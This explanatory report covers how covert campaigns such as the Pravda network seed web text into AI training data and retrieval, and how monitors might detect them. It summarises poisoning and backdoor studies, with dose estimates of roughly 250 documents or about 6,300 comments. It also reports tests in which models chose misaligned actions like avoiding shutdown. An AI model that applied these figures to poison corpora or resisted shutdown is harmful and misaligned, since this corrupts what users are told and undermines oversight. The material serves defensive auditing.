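# Detecting and auditing covert campaigns to seed AI training data

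## What covert corpus seeding is and how web text becomes training data

The Pravda network is a group of automated websites that republish pro-Russian material from Russian state media and Telegram channels in dozens of languages. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington research group, puts the output of the network's 97 sites at more than 3.6 million articles a year. No human has ever read most of them, according to *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. The sites have no search function and scroll badly, and the American Sunlight Project concluded that their most likely audience was software, including the programs that collect text for language models.

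Corpus seeding means publishing content to get it into the text (the corpus) from which AI models learn. A covert campaign is coordinated publishing that hides its common sponsor or purpose from readers. Covert corpus seeding therefore combines coordination, concealment, and the aim of reaching AI systems. A monitor (a platform, researcher or AI developer looking for such campaigns) has to show each of these separately, because good evidence for one can leave another unproven.

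NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes 37 websites. All but one were registered within eight minutes on September 15, which is strong evidence of coordination. Ten of them posed as local news outlets, and NPR could not find out who ran them, so there is little doubt about concealment. All 37 also explicitly allow a long list of AI companies' crawlers. This shows that the operator wanted AI systems to read the sites, but not whether the goal was to influence future training data or current chatbot answers. With an election seven weeks away, influencing current answers seems likelier.

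The aim is also the hardest property to establish for the Pravda network. The American Sunlight Project suggested that, instead of or in addition to shaping language models, the operators may want to saturate the web, or may want people to see the same claim in several places, since repetition makes a claim more believable. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in April 2026, treats the intention to shape language models as almost certain. The Decoder reported that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, told a local conference that more diverse information has more influence on the training of future AI. His remark is evidence that the idea was in circulation, but weaker evidence of what the Pravda operators intend.

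A company that publishes under its own name so that chatbots will recommend it is doing a form of marketing called generative engine optimization. A group that writes texts for future models to learn from, and says so, is seeding openly. Either activity becomes covert seeding when the publishers coordinate and hide the sponsor or the purpose from readers.

### From web page to model

Suppose a campaign publishes an article on a website it owns. Before the article can affect a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, it must pass through several steps that together exclude most web text.

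A crawler has to fetch the page first. Common Crawl, the largest public web crawl, releases a new collection of roughly 2 billion pages about once a month. Site owners influence this step through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit, and through a sitemap, which lists the site's addresses. In November 2024 Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site; a year later, DFRLab found about 40,000. But an address in the crawl's index does not prove that the crawl holds the page's text, because Common Crawl saves raw HTML and does not run the JavaScript that many modern sites use to load their content. DFRLab spot-checked archived pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that distributes Chinese state media under other names, and found pages with no article text.

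Next, extraction software reduces the HTML to plain text and discards menus and other boilerplate. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much inserted text is lost from this step onward. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release and found public comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped test text into those comments in a simulation, without posting anything to the live web. Extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.

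Then come the filters. Most pipelines that start from Common Crawl share one design, according to *FLUX* (2026), with rules against repetition, a language detector and a coarse quality threshold. Graf and colleagues ran the filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Of the pages with comments, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of the remainder passed the English-language filters, and 47.1% of what was left passed the quality classifier. About 5.5% got through all three. Multiplying the stages gives

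0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

This is the inclusion probability, the chance that a page on which someone attempts seeding ends up in the final training corpus with the seeded text in it. The first factor doesn't apply to a campaign that owns its websites, because it doesn't need to post in other people's comment sections, and the other two multiply to about 4%. But that would be a poor estimate for the Pravda sites, because Graf and colleagues measured ordinary pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and they filtered for English, while much of the Pravda network publishes in other languages.

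Deduplication removes copies. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, in which deleting exact copies cut 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion. A blacklist of spam and adult domains then cut those to 39.1 billion. Exact deduplication compares fingerprints of whole documents, so it misses a network's translations of a single article, which all have different fingerprints. In the test by Graf and colleagues, a deduplication filter did not affect survival.

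None of these steps checks who paid for a text or whether it is true. Developers have to add such checks themselves. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, removed domains under EU sanctions and the Pravda network from its data. To their knowledge, no one had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way before.

The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented this stage for a fully open model in *Olmo 3*. They started with a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned text and drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it, repeating some of the higher-quality text. A page in the pool may therefore appear in training several times or not at all. Pretraining produces a base model, and instruction training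 then teaches it to answer questions and follow requests. In the small models that Graf and colleagues trained, instruction training weakened the effect of seeded text but did not remove it.

### Retrieval

A chatbot can also repeat a page that was not in its training data. In retrieval, the system searches the web while it answers, fetches pages and summarizes them, without changing its weights.

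This route is fast. The 37 American sites went up in mid-September, and by late October ChatGPT cited at least one of them in 19 of its 37 answers to NPR's questions about congressional candidates. Gemini and Google's AI Overviews cited none, so the results depend a good deal on how each company selects sources. NPR asked each question only once, and chatbot answers vary. When NPR asked about five candidates for city councils in Michigan, ChatGPT cited the network every time. Such questions are often data voids, meaning that few reliable pages cover them and whoever does publish dominates the results.

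It is less clear how much covert networks gain from retrieval overall. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analyzed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during the Latvian election of 2026. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. Yet the Pravda network supplied only 44 of 4,531 such citations, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. Overt sources, such as the Russian foreign ministry and Sputnik, supplied far more. Exposure did not rise before the vote, and the researchers attributed the differences mainly to the assistants' retrieval practices.

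GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a worse result, with two models repeating contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten answers. This is hard to compare with the Latvian study's result, because GDI searched for data voids and counted claims, while the Latvian study counted citations. The Latvian study found those citations most often on well-documented topics and judged the answers generally factual. Neither result is evidence about training, because a citation comes from retrieval. A model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without a link.

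The two routes call for different remedies. Against retrieval, a company can block a domain when its system answers, and GDI suggests an exclusion list that is updated as investigators attribute new sites. But domain blocking misses material on other sites. *SWARM* (2026) presents 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained coders labelled for support of Russian propaganda narratives. A domain blocklist missed most of the supporting pages because mainstream sites also carry such content. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, and blocking the Pravda domains does not exclude the text of those pages.

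Blocking a web address does not remove text that a model has already learned in training. DFRLab considers full retraining the only fix, while Graf and colleagues write only that mitigation may require it.

### What a monitor can see, and when

An outsider's view gets worse the further a text travels towards the model.

| Stage | What a monitor can observe | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
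| Publication | Pages, posting times, domain registrations, robots.txt and sitemaps | Contracts, payments, intentions |
| Crawl | Common Crawl's searchable index and the archived pages | AI companies' private crawls |
| Extraction, filtering, deduplication | Open corpora, and the result of running public tools on an archived page | Closed developers' filters and blacklists |
| Pretraining | The exact data mix of a fully open model; for many others, only a cutoff date | Closed developers' document lists |
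| Instruction training | The answers of the finished model, and the base model's completions if the developer has released it | How much the chat model's training masks |
| Retrieval | The links in an answer | Pages that the system fetched and did not cite |

Before training, a monitor can search a corpus for a sentence and count the copies. After training, the monitor has to infer what a model learned from how it behaves, and a suitable model to test may not exist. DFRLab used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base because few developers release base models that large. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so the lab could not evaluate how much Pravda text large models have memorized.

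The difference in cost is even larger. To keep a known domain out of a corpus, a developer adds it to a blacklist that most pipelines already use. By contrast, training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to the base model, which a developer would have to redo first. Llama 3.1 405B has more than twelve times as many parameters.

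### How the idea developed

People were writing web text for machines before language models existed. Search engine optimization dates from the 1990s, and search spam, pages that exist only to climb the rankings, developed alongside it. Machine learning researchers meanwhile studied data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. An early public example was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down after 16 hours in 2016 because trolls had got it to post inflammatory tweets. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) places Tay first in a series that continues with troll farms and mass-produced web text. According to Graf and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could poison pretraining data by editing Wikipedia or buying web addresses that datasets point to.

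The two lines met in the Pravda network. In February 2024, VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign information operations, described the network as a channel for pro-Russian content in Europe. On 26 February 2025, the American Sunlight Project argued that the network's main audience was automated systems, and named the technique LLM grooming. The Project described it as a much more covert way into training datasets than data poisoning. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, built on this in March with an audit of ten chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) brought the audit to a wider public.

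The term has since been used more loosely. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, separates a narrow sense, the contamination of training corpora, from a broad one that includes retrieval and malicious prompts. The American Sunlight Project's own later definition, in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, is the mass production and duplication of false narratives online to manipulate the outputs of language models, which covers both training and retrieval. The distinction affects how to read claims of contamination. Danet writes that the Pravda network measurably contaminated major Western models, but as of April 2026 DFRLab still had no large open model recent enough to test for contamination through training data.

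The figure of 3.6 million articles is also an estimate that has come to be cited as fact. *TildeOpen LLM* gives it as the network's output in 2024, but the Project calculated it by counting what ten sites published over 48 hours in early 2025 and scaling up the mean. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of that sample. The true number is probably higher, because the sample did not include the site aimed at the United States, which published more in 48 hours than all ten sites combined.

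By 2026 researchers were finding the same methods, or at least the same results, well beyond Russia. Glassbridge served Chinese state media, and the 37 American sites served candidates for office. Commercial text spreads this way too. Advertisers pay for press releases that circulate on Glassbridge domains, and DFRLab got Llama to complete the phone numbers and addresses in announcements by PR firms linked to the network. We don't know whether the advertisers wanted this. Unlike the network's news pages, the press releases don't depend on JavaScript, so Common Crawl could read them.

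## How many seeded pages it takes to matter

A monitor can't investigate every press release that reaches Common Crawl, so it needs to know roughly how much seeded text is enough to change a model. The usual starting point is 250 documents, a figure from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch to find out whether larger models need more poisoned text. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular string, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Here, the hidden behaviour was producing gibberish.

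Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Every size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and on double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's output, which is higher the less predictable the text is. They counted a rise of 50 as a working backdoor. With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The effect was about the same across sizes, although the poisoned share of the training text fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

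This doesn't mean that 250 web pages can change what a chatbot says about a company. A trigger is a rare string, so clean documents teach the model nothing about what should follow it and probably don't counteract the poisoned ones. But a model learns about a well-known company from many other pages, which can counteract the seeded ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive instruction training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. In a second experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

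### From training documents to web pages

The 250 documents have to be in the corpus, and for public comments Graf and colleagues put the inclusion probability at only about 0.13%. Their method, HALFLIFE, treats it as a product of three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The factors stand for finding a page that takes comments, getting the text through extraction and getting it past the developer's filters. To get *n* documents into the corpus, a campaign must attempt *n* divided by the product:

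250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

That figure assumes pages drawn at random from the crawl, 96.6% of which have no comments. On pages that do have them, a comment only has to survive extraction and filtering, so the campaign would leave about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments. A monitor should use this smaller number, because it counts the comments that could be found online.

The estimate may be off in either direction. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account, and some sites have bot protections that don't show in the HTML. AI companies' private crawlers and filters may also behave differently from Common Crawl and Dolma 3. However, ordinary comments passed the filters slightly more often than the test comments (7.2% against 5.5%). Revising the test comments over several rounds did not significantly improve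 their survival.

Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web pages before training, which protects much better against gibberish than against ordinary-sounding propaganda. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, a gibberish backdoor similar to the one above survived in 1.2% of them, while claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. If a developer trained only on paraphrased pages, an attacker would need to plant about 21,000 backdoor documents for 250 to survive, but a campaign for a company would need only about 1.5 pages for each one that survived.

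Programmatic advertising, the automated sale of ad space, doesn't work for seeding training data, even though a buyer can reach thousands of sites without their owners approving each ad. The publisher's page holds an empty slot and a script that runs an auction and fetches the winning ad when a visitor's browser opens the page. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it usually archives the slot empty. Graf and colleagues found that 92.9% of more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages were empty placeholders, and they found no text ads.

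Graf and colleagues then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts. About three quarters of the slots filled with an iframe, a separate document from another server that text extraction can't read. Another 5.6% held text in the page itself, but that text was Google's own topic links or stray code. P(captured) is therefore practically zero, and so is the product. The test left out sponsored articles, which the publisher places in the page as ordinary text, so this result does not cover them.

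### Shifting a preference

Most known campaigns promote a message, so an experiment on opinions is more relevant. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in short passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then measured how often a model gave a statement favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped.

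Without seeded text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the promoted company in 52.5% of cases. At the lowest dose, it did so in 63.7% of cases, a shift of 11.2 points, but after instruction training the shift was only 2.3 points. At the highest dose, with a hundred times as much seeded text, the shift was 19.0 points before instruction training and 2.6 points after. The extra text clearly affected the base model but made almost no difference to the instruction-trained model that people would use.

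Even the 2.3-point shift could easily be chance, because the test had only 60 held-out questions, 20 for each pair of companies, and the shift amounts to between one and two of them. But when the passages were in a chat format, all fifteen combinations of model size and dose showed a positive shift after instruction training (though they share five baselines, so they aren't fifteen independent results). At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Passages without question-and-answer labels, the format closest to a normal article, left a shift of −0.3 points in the largest model. Commercial chatbots are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters, and if the share of the shift that remains keeps falling with size, instruction training would remove most of a preference planted this way.

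The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a dose of 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, not far from the 420,000 in the backdoor experiment. The passages averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so that dose is about 10,000 passages. A campaign would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into a corpus.

### Count or share

A large modern corpus might hold 15 trillion tokens. If the effect depends on the number of seeded passages, 10,000 are still enough. If it depends on their share of the corpus, the 0.001% dose becomes 150 million tokens, or about 3 million short passages, almost 300 times as many. To place that many by commenting on randomly drawn pages, a campaign would have to attempt about 2.2 billion pages, roughly a whole monthly release of Common Crawl.

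The training runs by Graf and colleagues allow a partial check, because different combinations of model size and dose sometimes led to similar amounts of seeded text. The token counts below are based on 40 tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Share of tokens | Seeded tokens | Shift in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 points |
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 |
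| 1.3B | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |
| 1.3B | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 |
| 1.3B | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 |

The shift mostly follows the number of seeded tokens rather than their share of the training data, and it levels off near 20 points. The second and third rows have nearly the same number of seeded tokens and similar shifts, although the shares differ tenfold, while the same share of 0.001% produced shifts from 3.0 to 11.2 points. This evidence isn't conclusive, because larger models may learn more from each example, and 15 trillion tokens is almost 300 times as much text as the largest of these runs used.

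The amount of other text on the subject also matters. Few web pages say outright that Citroën is better than Renault or the reverse, so there was probably little text to counteract the seeded passages. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied facts that models already know, such as the capital of France. They continued training models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 such facts and varied the share of false texts. When 10% were false, the models favoured the false answer in 5–9% of cases. At 50% the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%.

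These percentages are shares of the texts about the facts in question, not of the whole web. This local share may be more useful to a monitor. A campaign that publishes 10,000 passages about a local candidate may supply nearly all of a model's training text about her, while 10,000 passages about the capital of France would be a tiny fraction of the text on that subject. But Churina and colleagues did not separate count from share either. They kept the training set the same size, so each increase in false texts also removed true ones, and they included no unrelated text that could have diluted the effect.

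A subject can still be vulnerable when there is plenty of reliable text about it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarizes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation at 0.001% of the training data raised the rate of harmful completions by 4.8%. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change. Misinformation presumably made up much more than 0.001% of the medical texts.

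The number of pages needed also depends on what counts as an effect. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, using 1,000 statements per fact. In direct comparisons, the models then preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In a game where a fixed rule picked one of eight cities based on the model's yes-or-no answers, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true statements. So an amount of false text that almost always changes the answer to a direct question may change few of the decisions that depend on that answer.

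In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts that blamed arsonists for Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. They trained a model on data that included 100 short passages, which made up 1.76% of the tokens in that run. Afterwards, 15 of the model's 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. This result fits either view, because the passages were few but made up a large share of the training data.

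Evidence is mixed on whether later training on clean data dilutes the effect of seeded pages. Clean training weakened the language-switching backdoor, but in one of the capital-city experiments, the number of prompts that drew a false answer rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 during further training without the false statements. In fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, mixing in clean examples can strengthen the poison's effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that 15,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect on a small Gemma model, whereas 2,500 among 97,500 clean ones produced the planted behaviour 92% of the time, in a single run. With only 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones lowered the rate once fewer than one poisoned example appeared per training batch. These fine-tuning results can't be applied directly to a web corpus, but they show that neither the number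 of poisoned examples nor their share determines the effect by itself.

Share has a clearer role when the aim is to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares ε of corrupted text and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C ε^a,

where C and a vary with model size and training time. They prove that if the training loss depends smoothly on ε, the exponent a should normally be 2, so half the share would do a quarter of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers.

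To explain this, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, with a parameter q describing how rare they are. The exponent relating damage to share is q/(q+2) when the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and 2 − 2/q when examples are abundant. For q = 2, these exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. Small shares may therefore do more harm than the smooth theory predicts, although the experiments used larger shares than backdoor studies do.

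### Changing how AI systems behave

Some projects publish positive stories about AI in the hope that future models will learn to behave like the characters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the underlying idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. One model also received 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers intend. In each of thousands of test scenarios, the models chose between an action their developers would intend and a misaligned one, such as avoiding a shutdown.

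The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the positive documents. On questions for which no one had generated documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Much of the difference remained after both models received the same instruction and preference training. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were then 34% and 9%.

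This is good evidence that text about AI can shape how a model behaves. It is much weaker evidence that stories on the open web will do so, because Tice and colleagues upsampled their documents, deliberately raising the share of such text in the training mix. The documents made up about 1% of the tokens, a thousand times the lowest dose in the experiment on companies. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 1% would be 150 billion tokens, or about 200 million documents of the same average length. Web text would also have to get through the crawler and filters, which these documents skipped.

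A publisher can't control when in training a model sees its documents either. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of positive documents during the last billion tokens of training, the base model's misalignment rate fell to 0.9%, lower than when they spread eleven times as many tokens over all of training. Negative documents spread throughout training raised the base model's rate only from 45% to 51%, while adding them at the end raised it to 73.5%. After instruction training, the model that had seen negative documents throughout was less misaligned than the ordinary one.

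The content matters too. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 positive documents about similar situations for each of 2,671 test scenarios. They also tried about 881 million tokens of general fiction with friendly AI characters, and reported a negative result. Those stories are the study's closest match to what people publish for future models to read.

The web's existing text does have an influence. A model trained without most of the ordinary discussion of AI chose the misaligned action 31% of the time instead of 45%, though the filter removed more than 9% of the pretraining data. Misalignment rates also settled early in the later stage of training, which suggests that less synthetic text might have been enough. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed quantity would work at any scale.

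### Thresholds for a monitor

An investigation seems worthwhile at the thresholds below. They come from experiments on small or medium-sized models, and none is a proven minimum for a commercial chatbot. The last column uses the survival rate of about 4% for comments on pages that accept them.

| Aim | Amount in the corpus | Equivalent in comments online |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a backdoor | 100 to 250 documents with the same unusual string | 2,500 to 6,300 |
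| Shift a preference on a thinly covered subject | About 10,000 short passages, or 500,000 tokens | 260,000 |
| Replace a well-documented fact | A tenth or more of all texts about that fact | Depends on the subject |
| Change how AI systems behave | About 1% of all tokens throughout training, or about 0.1% if added near the end | Out of reach |
| Make a model worse in general | A noticeable share of the whole corpus | Out of reach |

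Instilling a preference could take fewer passages. About 500 moved the smallest base model by 3 points, but a shift of that size would probably not survive instruction training in a larger model. If the effect depends on the passages' share of the corpus, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need 3 million passages. A monitor that wants to avoid missing campaigns should use the absolute count instead, since it gives the lower threshold and fits the existing training runs better. With retrieval, one page can be enough when a chatbot finds little else on a question.

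A backdoor takes too few texts to show up as unusual volume. Six thousand comments spread over 6,000 sites would not stand out, so a monitor has to search for the repeated string. To detect seeded opinions and facts, it has to count the texts that make each claim and compare that number with everything else published on the subject. The Pravda network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year, far more than 10,000, but they cover thousands of news stories in dozens of languages. A single claim about a little-known politician, repeated across all 97 sites for a few months, would be a better candidate for investigation than the network's total output.

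## What data a monitor may lawfully collect

A monitor has to copy a great deal of other people's writing and speech to measure what share of the texts on a subject make a particular claim. It may generally copy what anyone can read without logging in, although countries differ on how it may store and publish the copies. It is much less likely to get the records that show who paid for a text. Platforms hold some of those records, and sponsors and their agencies hold the rest.

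A campaign's own websites are easy to collect from. The Pravda sites are open to any visitor, and the 37 American sites explicitly invite AI companies' crawlers. Social platforms are harder because they usually forbid scraping (automated collection) in their terms of service and can block it technically. The EU has responded by giving researchers a right to platform data.

### Public posts on large platforms in the EU

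The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, those that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. These rules don't require smaller forums and video sites to give researchers any data.

Article 40(12) requires the very large services to give researchers access, without undue delay, to data that anyone can see in their interfaces. The research must contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to elections and public debate. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that their research needs the data and that the request is proportionate.

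The European Commission first enforced Article 40 in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on data access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's reasoning. X had offered researchers roughly what any customer could buy for $5,000 a month, and the Commission held that such charges unlawfully restrict research. Researchers don't need a university post to use Article 40(12) and may live outside the EU, provided that their research concerns risks inside it.

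X had also demanded proof that applicants would study EU risks directly and exclusively. That would shut out most work on influence campaigns, since the same data usually covers several countries. The Commission rejected this reading. According to netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act*, researchers don't have to prove that the data they request can be used only to study EU risks.

The decision matters most for scraping. A platform may not impose a blanket ban on it through its terms of service, and a researcher who meets the conditions needs no prior permission. The Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay. The 37 American sites appeared only seven weeks before the election, so a team that had to wait that long for a platform's approval could easily miss a similar campaign. The right to start scraping at once may therefore be more useful to a monitor than the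 right to apply for approval.

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit as a very large platform, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. The DSA gives newly designated services four months to comply, so their duties begin around December. The effect is fairly clear for Reddit, because most of its posts and comments are public. Article 40(12) probably covers little of ChatGPT's output, because each answer is shown to only one user. Measuring how often ChatGPT cites the Pravda network across all users would require non-public data. No one has yet tested whether designation as a search engine also gives researchers access to training data.

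### Data that the public cannot see

Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as how many people saw a post, how the platform recommended it, or which accounts the platform had already linked to each other. Only vetted researchers can get it. Besides meeting the conditions above, they must belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

The procedure comes from a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025. It has applied since 29 October 2025, according to the Communications Regulation Commission's *Technical conditions and procedures*, a notice from Bulgaria's regulator. The steps are as follows:

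1. The researcher describes the project, the data and the security measures in an application on the Commission's data access portal.
2. The application goes to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator, of the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. For Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The researcher's own national regulator can give a first opinion.
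3. The coordinator has up to 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request that sets out the data and the form of access, which may be a secure environment that the data cannot leave.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create serious risks to security or confidential information.
5. The platform gives the researcher access.

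The regulator decides who qualifies for vetted access under Article 40(4), whereas a researcher using Article 40(12) first has to persuade the platform. Having the regulator decide should make refusals easier to challenge, but the process allows 80 working days (16 weeks), plus 15 days for the platform. Vetted access therefore suits the study of a campaign after it has ended.

A request must also be narrow. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* requires the requested data to be limited in scope, necessary and proportionate. A team that asks for the upload and recommendation records of 400 accounts it already suspects has a better chance of approval than one that asks for everything posted about an election. But a monitor often needs a broad sample to find suspect accounts in the first place, and that sample has to come from public data.

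*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers in an 18-month pilot with the Commission and national regulators, found that significant barriers remained in practice when the delegated act was adopted. The DSA also leaves open what a rejected researcher can do, since, according to Peers, EU case law has not yet settled whether individuals can sue a very large platform for breaking the Act or must leave enforcement to the Commission.

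### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

X's record shows that a legal right to data can provide little access without enforcement. Marsh and Seiling report that for five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. It later assigned three part-time employees to the task. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%.

*X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) cites a worse figure from a tracker to which researchers send their correspondence with platforms. None of the applicants to X in the tracker received direct access. The two figures are compatible because people who struggled with an application have more reason to report it. Both suggest that an application to X had almost no chance of success.

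In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, screen their applications faster and remove the terms that prohibit them from scraping. X has until January 2027 to do this and must then submit an independent audit. The board through which national regulators advise the Commission judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures.

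X is challenging the fine in the EU courts. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the challenge. If X wins, the courts could also reject the Commission's reading of costs, delay and scraping. Until they rule, that reading is the best available guide to Article 40(12), though the Commission's decision formally binds only X.

The cases against Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, and the companies can still respond. Burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

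Meta settled other parts of the same case on 30 November 2026 with binding commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions, but these do not help researchers. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* lists disinformation and the lack of a real-time election-monitoring tool among the subjects still under investigation. The Commission had not fined TikTok under the DSA by early November 2026, when it accused the company of a further breach, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026).

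### Personal data and political opinions

A monitor with a right to receive data must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the data is personal. A creator's name, channel and recorded voice are personal data even if she published them herself, and anyone who collects them needs a lawful basis under Article 6. A public university usually relies on its task in the public interest, which must be set out in law. A charity or company usually relies on legitimate interests, so it must need the data for a genuine purpose that the creator's interests don't outweigh. A monitor can meet this test more easily when comparing the wording of election videos than when archiving everything the same people post about their families.

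Under the GDPR, using software to evaluate someone's behaviour from personal data counts as profiling. This would include a coordination score, which measures how much more alike two accounts behave than chance or shared interests would explain. Profiling for research is lawful on the same bases as other processing, but a project likely to put people at high risk needs a written impact assessment before it starts. The risk here is that a false match could label a real person as a paid propagandist.

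Article 9 forbids processing special categories of data, which include political opinions, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that a person has manifestly made public. Another covers research with proper safeguards and a basis in EU or national law, so its scope differs between member states.

A monitor can record a creator's endorsement of a candidate in a public video, because she has made that opinion public. This does not extend to opinions that a classifier infers from the accounts she follows. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 of the GDPR also protects information that reveals such a trait only indirectly. A monitor is therefore on safer ground labeling a video's message ("repeats claim A") than its creator's politics. Labeling the message is usually also the better method, because a paid creator may not believe it.

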